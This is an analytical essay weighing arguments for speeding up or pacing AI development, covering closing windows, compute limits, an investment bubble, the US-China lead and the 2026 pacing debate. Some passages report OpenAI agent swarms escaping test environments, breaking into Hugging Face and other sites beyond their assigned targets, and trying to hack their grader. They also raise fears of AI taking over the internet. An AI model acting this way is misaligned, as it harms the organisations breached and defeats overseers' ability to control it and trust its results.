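Commenters on the post argued about most of these quantities. One put the chance that scarce resources would halve income per head in many rich countries within fifty years at less than 1%. If that were the only way for the window to close, h would be about 0.02% a year and the break-even risk only 0.2%. Others argued about L, disagreeing over whether survivors of a collapse could rebuild an industrial society. Pessimists said that miners had already taken the ores and fuels within reach of simple tools. Optimists replied that ruined cities would be full of usable steel, and that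 even a poor farming society could spare a few people for science. If recovery had a 90% chance, L would fall to roughly 10%, and the 6.5% in the table to 0.65%.

Another commenter wanted to "take special care to check what floor it's on" before running towards rwallace's window. They also pointed out that holding back one technology might greatly reduce the risk from that technology while only slightly increasing the risk of stagnation. I found no answer to this in the post.

 

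A third raised a case from 1940, when Leo Szilard wanted to keep a measurement on graphite secret and Enrico Fermi wanted to publish it. The measurement stayed secret, and German physicists, who never learned that purified graphite would work in a reactor, relied on scarce heavy water instead. The secrecy slowed one line of research without ending scientific progress.

Accelerationists have a better argument about the effects of halting a technology. The short essay *Safe Stasis Fallacy* criticises the assumption that society stays the same if technology does. Opponents of nuclear power did not reduce the demand for electricity, so where they succeeded, people burned more coal. The essay treats such choices as trade-offs between risks, and leaves open whether it is safer to speed up AI development or stop it.

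### Running out of people

Later writers strengthened the stagnation argument. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), the economist Charles Jones described how stagnation could happen without a collapse. New ideas come from people, so if the population keeps shrinking, fewer and fewer ideas appear and living standards level off. Suppose, as a simplification, that productivity grows by 2% a year today and the number of researchers falls by 1% a year. Growth then declines at the same rate as the number of researchers, and all future growth adds up to 0.02 / 0.01 = 2 in log terms. Incomes level off at e², or about 7.4, times today's level.

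That window closes very slowly. Half of the remaining growth would take about 70 years, and United Nations forecasters expect the world's population to keep rising until the 2080s.

The philosopher William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), worried that technological progress could stall when people had weapons that could end civilisation but no good defence against them. If the danger were 0.1% a year, the chance of destruction would be 63% over a thousand years of stagnation and 0.5% over five extra years. By 2025 MacAskill was more worried about speed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which he wrote with Fin Moorhouse, warned that AI might squeeze a century of technological progress into a decade, before institutions could adapt.

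Popular accelerationist writers of the same period paid less attention to probabilities. In 2022 the physicist Guillaume Verdon, under the pseudonym Beff Jezos, helped start "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, a movement whose supporters regard the growth of intelligence and energy use as a natural process that people should help along. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and named existential risk among the ideas he opposed. In 2025 his firm helped launch Leading the Future, an electoral campaign group with more than $100 million to spend against strict AI rules.

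Andreessen also argued in 2023 that it was a category error to think AI might decide to kill people, which puts the risk r close to zero. Someone who believes that doesn't need a closing window to justify speed, because they would accept so small a risk anyway. Their disagreement with safety researchers is about the size of r, which arguments about urgency don't help settle.

### Will progress slow around 2030?

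A more technical argument, made in *Will we have AGI by 2030?* by the careers charity 80,000 Hours (updated October 2026), is that the resources behind AI progress cannot keep growing at their present rate much beyond 2030. Computing power for AI is growing threefold a year, partly because chipmakers have been switching capacity from phones to AI. AI chips already take up about half of the most advanced production. Once that share doubles, growth will depend on new factories, which need lithography machines that only ASML makes.

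80,000 Hours thinks ASML might be able to support only 20% annual growth in chip production from 2029. If the chips also improved by 30% a year, computing power would grow by roughly 50% a year instead of tripling. Progress that used to take two years would take three to five, or five to seven if the research workforce also grew much more slowly. Electricity is another limit, since a tenfold expansion after 2028 could require 40% of the American supply.

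80,000 Hours concludes that transformative AI will probably come either soon or much later. It very roughly estimates a 40% chance that it arrives in the next few years, a 30% chance that it arrives later but before 2036, and a 30% chance of everything else. It warns that these figures can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

The research group Epoch AI had reached a similar view in 2025 from construction times. An AI company can rent a few processors almost immediately, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. A very large data centre with its own power plant takes two or three years, and a new chip factory takes four or five. Investors also want to see what each expansion earns before they pay for the next, so every tenfold increase adds about a year to the wait. On the old trend, OpenAI would have owned a trillion dollars' worth of computing power by about 2030.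 Epoch AI expected the longer waits to delay this until around 2035. It accepted that the effect might be only half as large and that some companies build much faster than others. xAI, for example, finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days.

Accelerationists can cite these forecasts as a reason to hurry, although 80,000 Hours uses them to urge people to work on reducing AI's dangers. But even if computing power grew by 50% a year, it would increase tenfold in less than six years. Someone who misses this window has to wait longer for AI, so L is the loss from the delay, which is far smaller than the loss from never having AI.

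Hurrying also helps only if AI would otherwise narrowly miss the period of fast growth. Suppose haste raises the chance of an early arrival from 40% to 45%, and a late arrival would lose 20% of the value at stake. The expected gain is 5% × 20%, or one percentage point of that value. If haste also adds three points of catastrophe risk in the 40% of cases where AI would have arrived early anyway, the expected loss is 1.2 points. These numbers are invented, but anyone who makes the argument needs to estimate the real ones, because most of the extra danger falls in cases where haste wasn't needed.

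### Faster progress in 2026

Recent evidence makes the 2030 date harder to rely on. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the record for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They found that, on a logarithmic scale, the loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast.

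One explanation for the jump in AI progress is that AI has started to speed up AI research. In *gw's Shortform*, the commenter gw (2026) suggests another explanation, which is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research all at once. If gw is right, the jump is largely catch-up and will not continue at the same pace.

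Pretraining loss also misses much of what makes models better. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) makes the same point about Anthropic's models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up around the time reasoning models arrived, though one of its four measures showed no change.

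Better data and model designs have also contributed to these gains. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using methods and data from each year between 2019 and 2025. They found that better data cut the computing power needed for a given result 12-fold, and better model designs 3.7-fold. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Epoch AI (2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1,000 today would cost less than 50 cents in three years.

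Abilities that only the richest companies can afford at the height of a boom soon become affordable to many others, so the end of the boom is unlikely to put them out of reach. 80,000 Hours fairly replies that researchers need computing power to discover better methods, so a shortage would slow those discoveries too. But if the acceleration of 2026 lasts, advanced AI may well arrive before the shortage does, and in that case, too, there is no need to take extra risks to finish before the boom ends.

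### How a bubble could leave something behind

Investors' confidence may fade before the chips wear out. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026), a working paper revised in July, explains how a temporary burst of overconfidence could make an economy permanently richer. It opens with John Maynard Keynes's remark in 1931, during the Depression, that the construction boom of 1925–29 had enormously enriched the world.

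In the model, AI capital such as data centres does work that people used to do. As it accumulates, output grows and more of the income goes to the owners of capital. Wealthy owners save a larger share, so they will accept a lower return. In the long run the return they require is

R = ρ / (1 + θW)

where W is their wealth, ρ is their impatience and θ is the strength of their wish to hold wealth. If ρ is 6%, for example, and θW rises from 0.5 to 2, the required return falls from 4% to 2%.

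This feedback can give the economy two stable conditions. In one, there is little AI capital and its owners are too poor to accept low returns, so nobody builds much more. In the other, there is a lot of AI capital and its owners are rich enough to maintain the whole stock. Investors who price everything correctly will never move a low-capital economy past the threshold between the two, because the high prices that would pay for the construction are justified only once the capital exists.

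Overconfident investors can. They believe AI capital will earn an extra return, x, so they bid up its price, and higher prices lead companies to build. When the extra return fails to appear, the belief fades:

x at time t = x₀ / (1 + λt)

Here x₀ is the starting belief and λ is how fast investors learn. The economy needs a minimum belief to stay on course for the high-capital condition. That minimum is constant until companies begin to deploy AI, then falls as they install more, and reaches zero at the threshold.

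Suppose investors initially expect an extra 4 points of return, and the minimum before deployment is 2 points. If λ is 0.25, their expectation takes four years to fall to 2 points, and if λ is 1, it takes one year. Companies have that long to start deploying AI, and must then build fast enough to keep the minimum below what investors expect. If they cross the threshold in time, prices still fall but the capital remains; otherwise, prices crash and the economy drifts back to where it began. If investors learn fast enough, the economy can't cross the threshold, however optimistic they were at the start.

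In the model, workers' share of income falls, but their wages never drop below the starting level, even after a failed boom, and end up higher if the boom succeeds. The owners of capital fund the construction by consuming less, and they bear the loss when prices correct, though they too end up richer if the threshold is crossed. Real workers are less well protected, because the model has no unemployment or bank failures and its workers own no shares, whereas many real workers have pensions invested in AI companies.

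Caballero's model comes closest to a rigorous case for using the boom while it lasts, but it includes no risk of catastrophe, so it cannot show that any value of r is acceptable. It also doesn't give a closing rate, because its numbers are illustrations. A failed boom returns people to roughly the lives they had before, so L is the difference in value between those lives and richer ones. Someone who thinks ordinary life today has 90% of the value of life with abundant AI should put L at 10%. Even if the boom had a 30% chance of ending each year and safety work cut the danger by 10% a year, the break-even risk would be 7.5%.

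In the model, there is also a benefit to building early, which is different from releasing systems early. A company could build data centres at full speed and still take an extra year to test the systems that run in them. But investors watch revenue, so a long delay might make them less willing to fund the construction.

### How much to stake

Executives often say that investing too little is riskier than investing too much. Alphabet's Sundar Pichai told investors this in July 2024. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2025 that Meta might misspend a couple of hundred billion dollars, but that being late to superintelligence would be worse. Both were weighing losses their own companies might suffer. Even if they are right about how many data centres to build, that doesn't justify any danger to the public.

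They may not be right about the money either, because a good bet can still be too large. The Kelly criterion, a formula from the 1950s, gives the share of their money that gamblers should stake on a favourable bet to make their money grow as fast as possible over many rounds. For an even-money bet that wins with probability p, the share is 2p − 1, which is 20% when the chance of winning is 60%. Here is what happens to $100 over 100 such bets, with the typical 60 wins and 40 losses.

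| Share staked each time | Typical result |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | $450 |
| 20% | $749 |
| 40% | $78 |
| 60% | 2 cents |
| 100% | Nothing, after the first loss |

The odds favour the gambler in every row, and the average result rises with the stake. But a few people with enormous winnings account for that average, and most people who bet too much end up poor.

The AI researcher Goertzel, building on a post by the critic Gary Marcus, applies this to the American economy. Each company may have sized its bet sensibly, but they have invested in one another and all depend on the same outcome, so together they have staked far too much. Goertzel blames the competition with China for making it hard for anyone to bet less. His example of excess is Leopold Aschenbrenner's hedge fund, which by his account had borrowed heavily and shrank from $45 billion to about $10 billion within days in July 2026,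 even though its view of AI may yet prove correct. (Goertzel overstates the rule when he writes that staking even slightly more than the Kelly share guarantees ruin. In the example above, money still grows at a stake of 30%, only more slowly.)

Goertzel expects a financial crash within a few years whether human-level AI arrives in 2029, in 2035 or later. In his middle scenario, AI companies earn $300–500 billion a year in 2028–30, when they need to refinance about $1.5 trillion of debt. This forecast assumes revenue doubles every 18 to 24 months from about $100 billion in 2026. According to 80,000 Hours, the revenue of frontier AI companies has been more than tripling every year. If it kept tripling, it would reach $900 billion in 2028, and the companies might be able to refinance their debt. Goertzel also promotes his own decentralised AI project as a remedy, which is a reason to check his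 figures.

A gambler following the Kelly criterion never stakes everything on a bet that might lose, however good the odds, because a gambler with nothing left cannot play again. An accelerationist could answer that the criterion assumes many rounds, whereas this window is the last chance. That answer works only if declining the bet would be about as bad as losing it. If people who decline can carry on living and try again later, the reason to keep something back still applies.

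### The autumn sell-off

Investors began to lose confidence in the autumn of 2026. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the Nasdaq Composite, a share index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% on 5 November, to about 12% below its October record. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, 2026) attributed the November fall to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction.

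A fall of 12% is fairly common and usually passes without a crash, so it is weak evidence that the boom is ending. In Caballero's model, prices fall whether the boom has succeeded or failed, and the outcome depends on how much companies have built by then, which share prices don't show directly. Executives who see share prices fall may still conclude that h has risen and hurry to launch products or raise money while they can. They would be right to hurry only if they would lose a great deal by waiting for the next boom.

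### What a burst bubble would cost

Bubbles have usually delayed technologies without ending them. Britain kept its railways after the mania of the 1840s. The telecoms crash around 2000 left a glut of unused optical fibre. Goertzel credits that glut with making later internet businesses cheap to run, and he expects an AI crash to leave cheap processors in the same way. AI has also recovered from a worse slump. 80,000 Hours recalls that the field was dead in the early 2000s and that deep learning later revived it using ideas from the 1970s and 1980s.

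Accelerationists reply that people will die if AI is delayed. rwallace wrote that more than 50 million people die every year for lack of better technology, and Bostrom's argument about mortality rests on the same fact. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. Even if AI would prevent all those deaths as soon as it arrived, delaying it by a year would save lives on average if that cut extinction risk by more than 0.75 percentage points.

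Suppose a crash delays powerful AI by ten years. About 7.5% of people would die in that time, and there would be a 1% chance that something other than AI destroyed civilisation. If safety work continued to lower the risk from AI by 10% a year, a 10% risk would fall to 3.7%, and a 20% risk to 7.4%. The table shows the percentage of the possible value that people could expect to keep.

| What counts, and today's risk | AI now | Ten-year delay with safety work | Ten-year delay without it |
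| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People alive today, 10% risk | 90 | 89 | 83 |
| People alive today, 20% risk | 80 | 86 | 74 |
| Humanity's survival, 10% risk | 90 | 95 | 89 |
| Humanity's survival, 20% risk | 80 | 92 | 79 |

The table favors the accelerationists, since new medicines need trials and factories even after they are invented. Even so, a ten-year delay is better than AI now in three of the four rows and almost as good in the other if safety work continues, though it is worse in every row if safety work stops.

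A crash could easily stop safety research. Companies short of money might cut it before they cut products, and many of the donors who pay for independent research hold much of their wealth in AI shares. People who had warned of imminent danger would also find it harder to get a hearing. Donors who want researchers to make use of a bust could sell some of their AI shares while prices are high and set the money aside to pay them through it.

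## The argument for preserving a national lead

American officials who want to stay ahead of China think that if they miss their chance, a rival government will take it. They therefore think they have more to lose than a company that misses the investment boom and can usually wait for the next one. Their argument for speed has four premises: the United States has a real lead in AI, the lead is shrinking, losing it would have grave consequences, and moving fast is the way to keep it.

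A national lead is one country's advantage over a rival in AI, measured in months of progress, computing power or deployment. The size of the lead currently differs greatly depending on the measure.

### How far ahead is the United States?

Chow (2026) reports in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that some experts thought American AI was at least three years ahead of China's when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The gap fell to months by early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. In July 2026, new models from Moonshot AI and Alibaba seemed to cut it to weeks for the first time. (Alibaba owns the newspaper that published Chow's article.) In January 2026, Epoch AI had made a more systematic comparison using an index of many benchmarks, and found that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average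 since 2023, and never by less than four.

At the end of October, Parrack still put the research lead at a few months.

| Date | What people compared | American lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2022 | AI technology in general | Three years or more |
| 2023 to January 2026 | Best models, by benchmark scores | Seven months on average |
| July 2026 | Newest public models | Weeks |
| October 2026 | Research and development | A few months |
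| October 2026 | Computing power | About nine to one |

Estimates of the American lead over China depend on when they are made. The gap looks small just after a Chinese release and grows again with the next American one, so an estimate of "weeks" in July and one of "a few months" in October could both be right. Most comparisons also leave out stronger models that companies have not released.

Chinese companies can catch up in models without catching up in chips. They can copy published methods, or use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. This is the main reason measures of the lead in models differ so much from measures of the lead in chips.

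A nine-to-one lead in computing power can also represent different lengths of time, depending on how fast China's computing power grows. If it tripled every year, the rate that 80,000 Hours gives for AI as a whole, China would reach today's American level in two years. If it grew by only 50% a year, China would need more than five. By then, the United States would have moved further ahead.

None of these figures shows what a country could do with its lead. Bauschard points out that the United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China has AI working in more factories, hospitals and government offices. A lead matters strategically when one side can do something the other can't counter, such as launch a cyberattack that the other can't detect or recover from. Bauschard wants people who warn about a Chinese lead to name the ability they fear and say how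 long the advantage would last.

### Does speed protect the lead?

The US lead in AI models has clearly shrunk since 2022, but that doesn't mean China will soon overtake the United States, because copying a leader is easier than passing one. A follower can close most of a three-year gap quickly and then stay a few months behind for a long time. There is also much less evidence that the US lead in computing power is shrinking.

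The premise about speed depends on how China makes progress. If Chinese companies matched each American model six months after its release, entirely by copying, American companies would stay six months ahead whether they doubled their pace or halved it, though doubling it would mean twice as much progress in each month. If Chinese companies instead worked independently at a steady pace, each month that American companies stopped would shorten their lead by a month.

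China probably does some of both. Chow describes its strategy as "fast following" combined with better algorithms. The more China relies on following, the less the United States loses by slowing down and the less it gains by hurrying. American companies competed hard from 2022 to 2026, but their lead in models still shrank. That is some evidence against relying on speed, although the lead might have vanished if they had gone slower.

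Theft makes speed an even less reliable way to preserve a lead. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal a finished model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. American companies are not on track to protect themselves against a determined state, so a company that moves faster might only produce a better model for a spy to steal.

### What China could do with a lead

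Amodei shares Bessent's fear of a Chinese lead. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, he argues that Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and that if those projects avoided disaster, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

Bauschard thinks this claim has been asserted more than demonstrated. Drones also need minerals, factories, trained engineers and military units that can use them, so a better AI model alone doesn't produce an army. But China is strong in manufacturing, and a country that can already build drones in huge numbers might gain more from better software than one that can't.

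Bauschard's better objection is that Amodei expects AI to transform nearly everything except politics. Amodei warns that AI systems could escape human control, but when he discusses China in the same essay, he assumes governments will still command them. If the systems are likely to escape, whoever builds them first may not win anything. Amodei's first reason partly answers this, since he allows that China could lose control of its AI. But it relies on American companies being substantially more careful, which they will remain only if they don't give up their precautions to win.

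### How the argument developed

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known version of the argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AGI by about 2027 and superintelligence soon after, and thought that a lead of a year or two could then bring decisive military superiority. He also wanted a large lead for safety, so that the United States could "cash in" part of it to work on alignment at the most dangerous stage.

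The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, sought to preserve the country's lead in AI. It called for lighter regulation, faster construction of data centres, more exports of American AI to allies and stricter enforcement of chip export controls. It also recommended research into how AI systems work, but it did not propose using any of the lead to slow development.

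Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* claims that China is several years behind in producing advanced chips in quantity, and that companies will very likely build the "country of geniuses" within those years (as quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). Amodei concludes that there is "no reason to give a giant boost" to China's AI industry during "this critical period". If that timing is right, the United States needs the chip gap to last only until powerful AI arrives, and long enough afterwards to make the AI safe.

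### The pacing debate of 2026

In the summer of 2026, the people building frontier AI began to ask publicly for a way to slow down. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026). *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for a slowdown, because every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. It did not call for an immediate slowdown. Its signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan.

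By September the *Pacing the Frontier* statement had 1,386 signatures. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had since left, added that pacing would work only internationally and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

*What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) describes the week the debate reached the wider public. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that he personally thought AI had a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade.

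Four days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons for a change of mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, attacking targets nobody had assigned them, and had tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

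Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with employee-like access, and committed Anthropic to this immediately. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. The national lead matters most to the agreement among democracies, because if China doesn't take part, companies in democracies can slow down only until Chinese companies catch up.

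Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, replied "Dario is right" within about an hour. Sam Altman agreed that afternoon. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, wrote that evening that the direction was correct but the details needed work. Mok thinks their concern about safety must be real at some level, but points out that they all also had large commercial and political interests at stake. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier, according to Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (2026).

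*Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) recounts that President Trump rejected pacing as a gift to China and called the premise a "sick conspiracy". Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. According to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026), Trump adviser David Sacks treated the alarm as a political ploy and suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation.

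The government did not oppose delay as consistently as these remarks imply. In June, Parekh writes, it had taken Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. After the September essay, the White House issued an accord on superintelligence that favoured measures similar to embedded evaluators, and moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

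The companies also had practical problems to solve. Leicht and Singer note that the companies had not agreed on what a slower pace meant, which could be a limit on what models can do or on the computing power used for research. They needed a way to check one another. Some people also argued that the president could use antitrust law against companies that coordinated a slowdown.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November), Amodei (2026) set out principles for American legislation, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI. Under the speed limit, companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

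Anthropic itself adopted only a 14-day wait. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) read the difference as a sign of investor pressure on companies. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said it would wait longer if its safety and security work had not progressed enough.

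Häggström (2026), who was nearly speechless at the 14-day wait, supposes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that AI might need six more generations to reach the critical level once it starts improving itself. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, longer than most estimates of the American lead in models. The real delay would be shorter than these totals because researchers could keep working with older models. Even so, a company that adopted the longer wait alone could fall behind, which may be why Amodei wants a law that binds its competitors too.

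*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that on the same day in early December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits. Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competition.

Chinese officials were no more enthusiastic than Trump. Leicht and Singer report that the foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call as "fearmongering", which they attribute partly to fierce opposition to American containment of China's economy. According to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*, China also called pacing a "Cold War tactic". Trump wants to win the race, while Amodei wants to slow it and still deny China the chips it needs to catch up. The two positions can look much alike from Beijing because both would leave China behind.

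### A prize or a reserve

People who agree about the size of a national lead can still disagree about how to use it. Some value the lead for its own sake and think every month of delay wastes part of it. Others value it because it gives the country time to work on safety, and in their view a country that never uses that time gains little from its lead except finishing first.

Suppose an American company has a system that carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and six months of safety work would halve that risk. The company believes a Chinese rival is nine months behind. The rival's system would carry a 40% risk, and if it worked, the outcome would be worth 70% as much as an American success. If a safe American launch is worth 100, a Chinese launch has an expected value of 0.6 × 70, or 42. L, the loss relative to a safe American launch, is therefore 58%.

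Launching today is worth 80. Waiting six months is worth 90, so the company should spend two-thirds of its lead.

But the company might have overestimated its lead. Say there is a 30% chance that the rival is only a little over three months behind. If the company takes the full six months, the rival may launch first.

| Plan | Lead is nine months | Lead is just over three months | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
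| Launch now | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Wait three months | 86 | 86 | 86 |
| Wait six months regardless | 90 | 42 | 76 |
| Wait up to six months, but launch first if the rival is about to | 90 | 86 | 89 |

The fixed six-month wait is now worse than launching today, and would be better only if the chance of the shorter lead were below about 21%. The company should still wait, because it can safely use the three months of lead it is sure to have. It would do even better by watching its rival and adjusting, so intelligence about Chinese progress is as useful to people who want to slow down as to people who want to race.

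A false alarm about China, like the one over the missile gap, would still lead the company to launch early and take more risk than necessary.

The harm from overestimating the lead also depends on the rival. If the Chinese system were as safe as the American one is today, and its success worth 90% as much as an American success, a Chinese launch would be worth 72 instead of 42. Waiting six months regardless would then average 85, which is better than launching now. An American company therefore has a selfish reason to want Chinese AI to be safe, because losing the race by overestimating its lead would be less dangerous.

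### Can computing power pay for a delay?

In an analysis for the research group Forethought, Parrack assumes that pacing would improve safety and examines whether the United States could do it without losing its overall lead in AI. Pacing here means running frontier research below full speed, for example by capping the computing power it uses, while continuing to deploy AI. Parrack concludes that the United States appears able to do this, because its advantage in computing power is more durable than its lead of a few months in research.

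Pacing might not slow a company down much. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments, took over a German software wiki to use as a message board, and got into a non-public Australian health statistics portal. OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity. Forced pauses and a cancelled release then set it back by weeks to months. A company that moved more steadily might avoid some of those interruptions, and it would also have time to protect its models from theft.

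The main argument for preserving a national lead is that more chips allow faster research. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. On these estimates, research speed rises roughly with the square root of computing power.

| Share of its computing power spent on research | Research speed compared with the Chinese company | Share left for safety, security and other uses |
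| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1.9 times | 0% |
| 57% | 1.4 times | 43% |
| 29% | Equal | 71% |

The table assumes that the Chinese company puts everything into research, which makes the American position look worse than it probably is. The square-root rule is a rough guess, but the last row doesn't depend on it, because companies with equal models and equal computing power should progress at about the same speed whatever the exact returns to adding more computing power.

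Parrack adds that the United States could deploy about nine times as much AI as China even if their models were equally good. If China used half its computing power for research and the United States matched that amount once, the United States would have 17 times as much left as China for deployment. If four American companies each matched it separately, the figure would be 14. But Bauschard's point about factories also applies here, since nine times as many AI workers can't make nine times as many drones without enough machinery.

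One of three objections Parrack considers is that China might pool its computing power while American companies could not. The leading American company has 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, so a pooled Chinese project would overtake it if that counterpart held less than 29% of China's total. If the counterpart held 20%, the pooled project would have 1.4 times as much as the American leader. This is a serious objection, but the United States has nine times as much computing power as China in total, and a joint American project with a third of the American total would have three times as much as all of China. The government would have to let the American companies cooperate, which is part of what the companies have asked for.

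Export controls might also fail while American companies were going slowly. If Chinese companies doubled their computing power, an American company would need 57% of its own, instead of 29%, to keep pace, leaving much less for safety. The doubling would take time because chips have to reach data centres with enough electricity, and American officials would probably notice many of them arriving. A plan to go slowly should therefore include a rule for speeding up again if the ratio of American to Chinese computing power falls below some level.

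The remaining objection is that the United States might lose its lead by accident. Suppose an American company slows down too much and falls three months behind a rival. If it returns to full speed and moves 1.9 times as fast as the rival, it will catch up in about three and a half months. So a lead in models is easier to recover than a lead in computing power.

That reply fails if the rival can use the three months to do something irreversible, or if the rival's better model is speeding up its research so much that extra chips no longer make up the difference. Parrack's case is therefore strongest for pacing that starts early, and weaker for a long delay when AI begins to automate research completely.

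### Export controls

Governments can also slow a rival instead of hurrying themselves. The United States introduced its first major controls on exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and Amodei proposes keeping them in place while seeking talks on safety. In the break-even formula, an effective control lowers the closing rate (h) without changing the rate of safety gain (g).

If g is 20% a year, L is 50% and h is 20%, the break-even risk is 25%, and a company whose system carries a 20% risk should launch. If export controls halve h, the break-even risk falls to about 17%, and the same company should wait. The controls give it more time without any cuts to testing, so someone can consistently support both pacing and strict export controls.

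Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei supports three bills in Congress. The Chip Security Act would require location checks on exported chips, the AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review sales of advanced chips to rivals, and the Match Act would press allies to adopt similar limits on chipmaking equipment. The equipment limits may matter most in the long run, because a country that can make its own advanced chips no longer needs to import them.

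American policy has not always been so strict. In December 2025, Trump said Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. This suggests that the government did not fully believe its own warnings about losing the race.

The controls have had a mixed record. Chinese companies narrowed the gap in models while the controls were in force, partly because a shortage of chips pushed them to find more efficient methods. Controls also encourage China to develop its own chip industry, so they may lower h for a few years and raise it later. They could still be worthwhile if powerful AI arrives within those years, as Amodei expects, but a mistake if it takes much longer.

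Controls can also strengthen China's preventive motive by making its future look worse. In a March 2025 report that Bauschard cites, FP Analytics warned that Chinese leaders might then act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects. Controls also make it harder to persuade Beijing that talk of safety is sincere. The United States could reduce the conflict by offering some access to chips in return for limits that both sides can verify, but it would give up part of its advantage for an agreement that might not last.

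### The case against racing, and the best case for it

The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the whole strategy in *Against Racing to AGI* (2025). They argue against the view that powerful countries serve their own interests by rushing to build AGI first, so their argument doesn't depend on governments caring about humanity as a whole.

They argue that racing would do more harm than its supporters admit, because it would raise the risk of catastrophe, leave less time for safety research to work, and make nuclear war more likely. They also doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers. If it couldn't, the prize would be smaller and L would be lower. They think countries could get most of the benefits with much less risk through cooperation, perhaps backed by carefully designed deterrence.

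The argument about what the winner would gain is probably the most useful, because people who want to race rarely defend their assumption that finishing first settles everything. A nuclear power that finished second would still have its weapons. The argument for cooperation is harder to judge after September 2026, when both governments rejected the companies' proposal within days. But they also agreed to a hotline that month, and Singer doubts that Beijing's refusal is permanent.

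Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with Trump. A more careful defender of speed would accept that AI is dangerous and ask who will build it if American companies don't. If China will go ahead regardless and take fewer precautions, an American delay replaces an American risk with a Chinese one. In the example above, a 20% risk looks less reckless because the alternative is a 40% risk with a worse result even if all goes well. If the choice were truly now or never, an American launch would be justified at any risk below 58%, and the argument wouldn't have to assume that nothing else mattered.

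The case becomes stronger if AI is about to automate AI research, because a small lead could then quickly become a large one. Suppose automation makes research ten times faster, and an American company reaches that stage three months before its rival. By the time the rival gets there, the American company will have made as much progress as would have taken 30 months at the old pace. A three-month delay just before automation would eliminate that lead.

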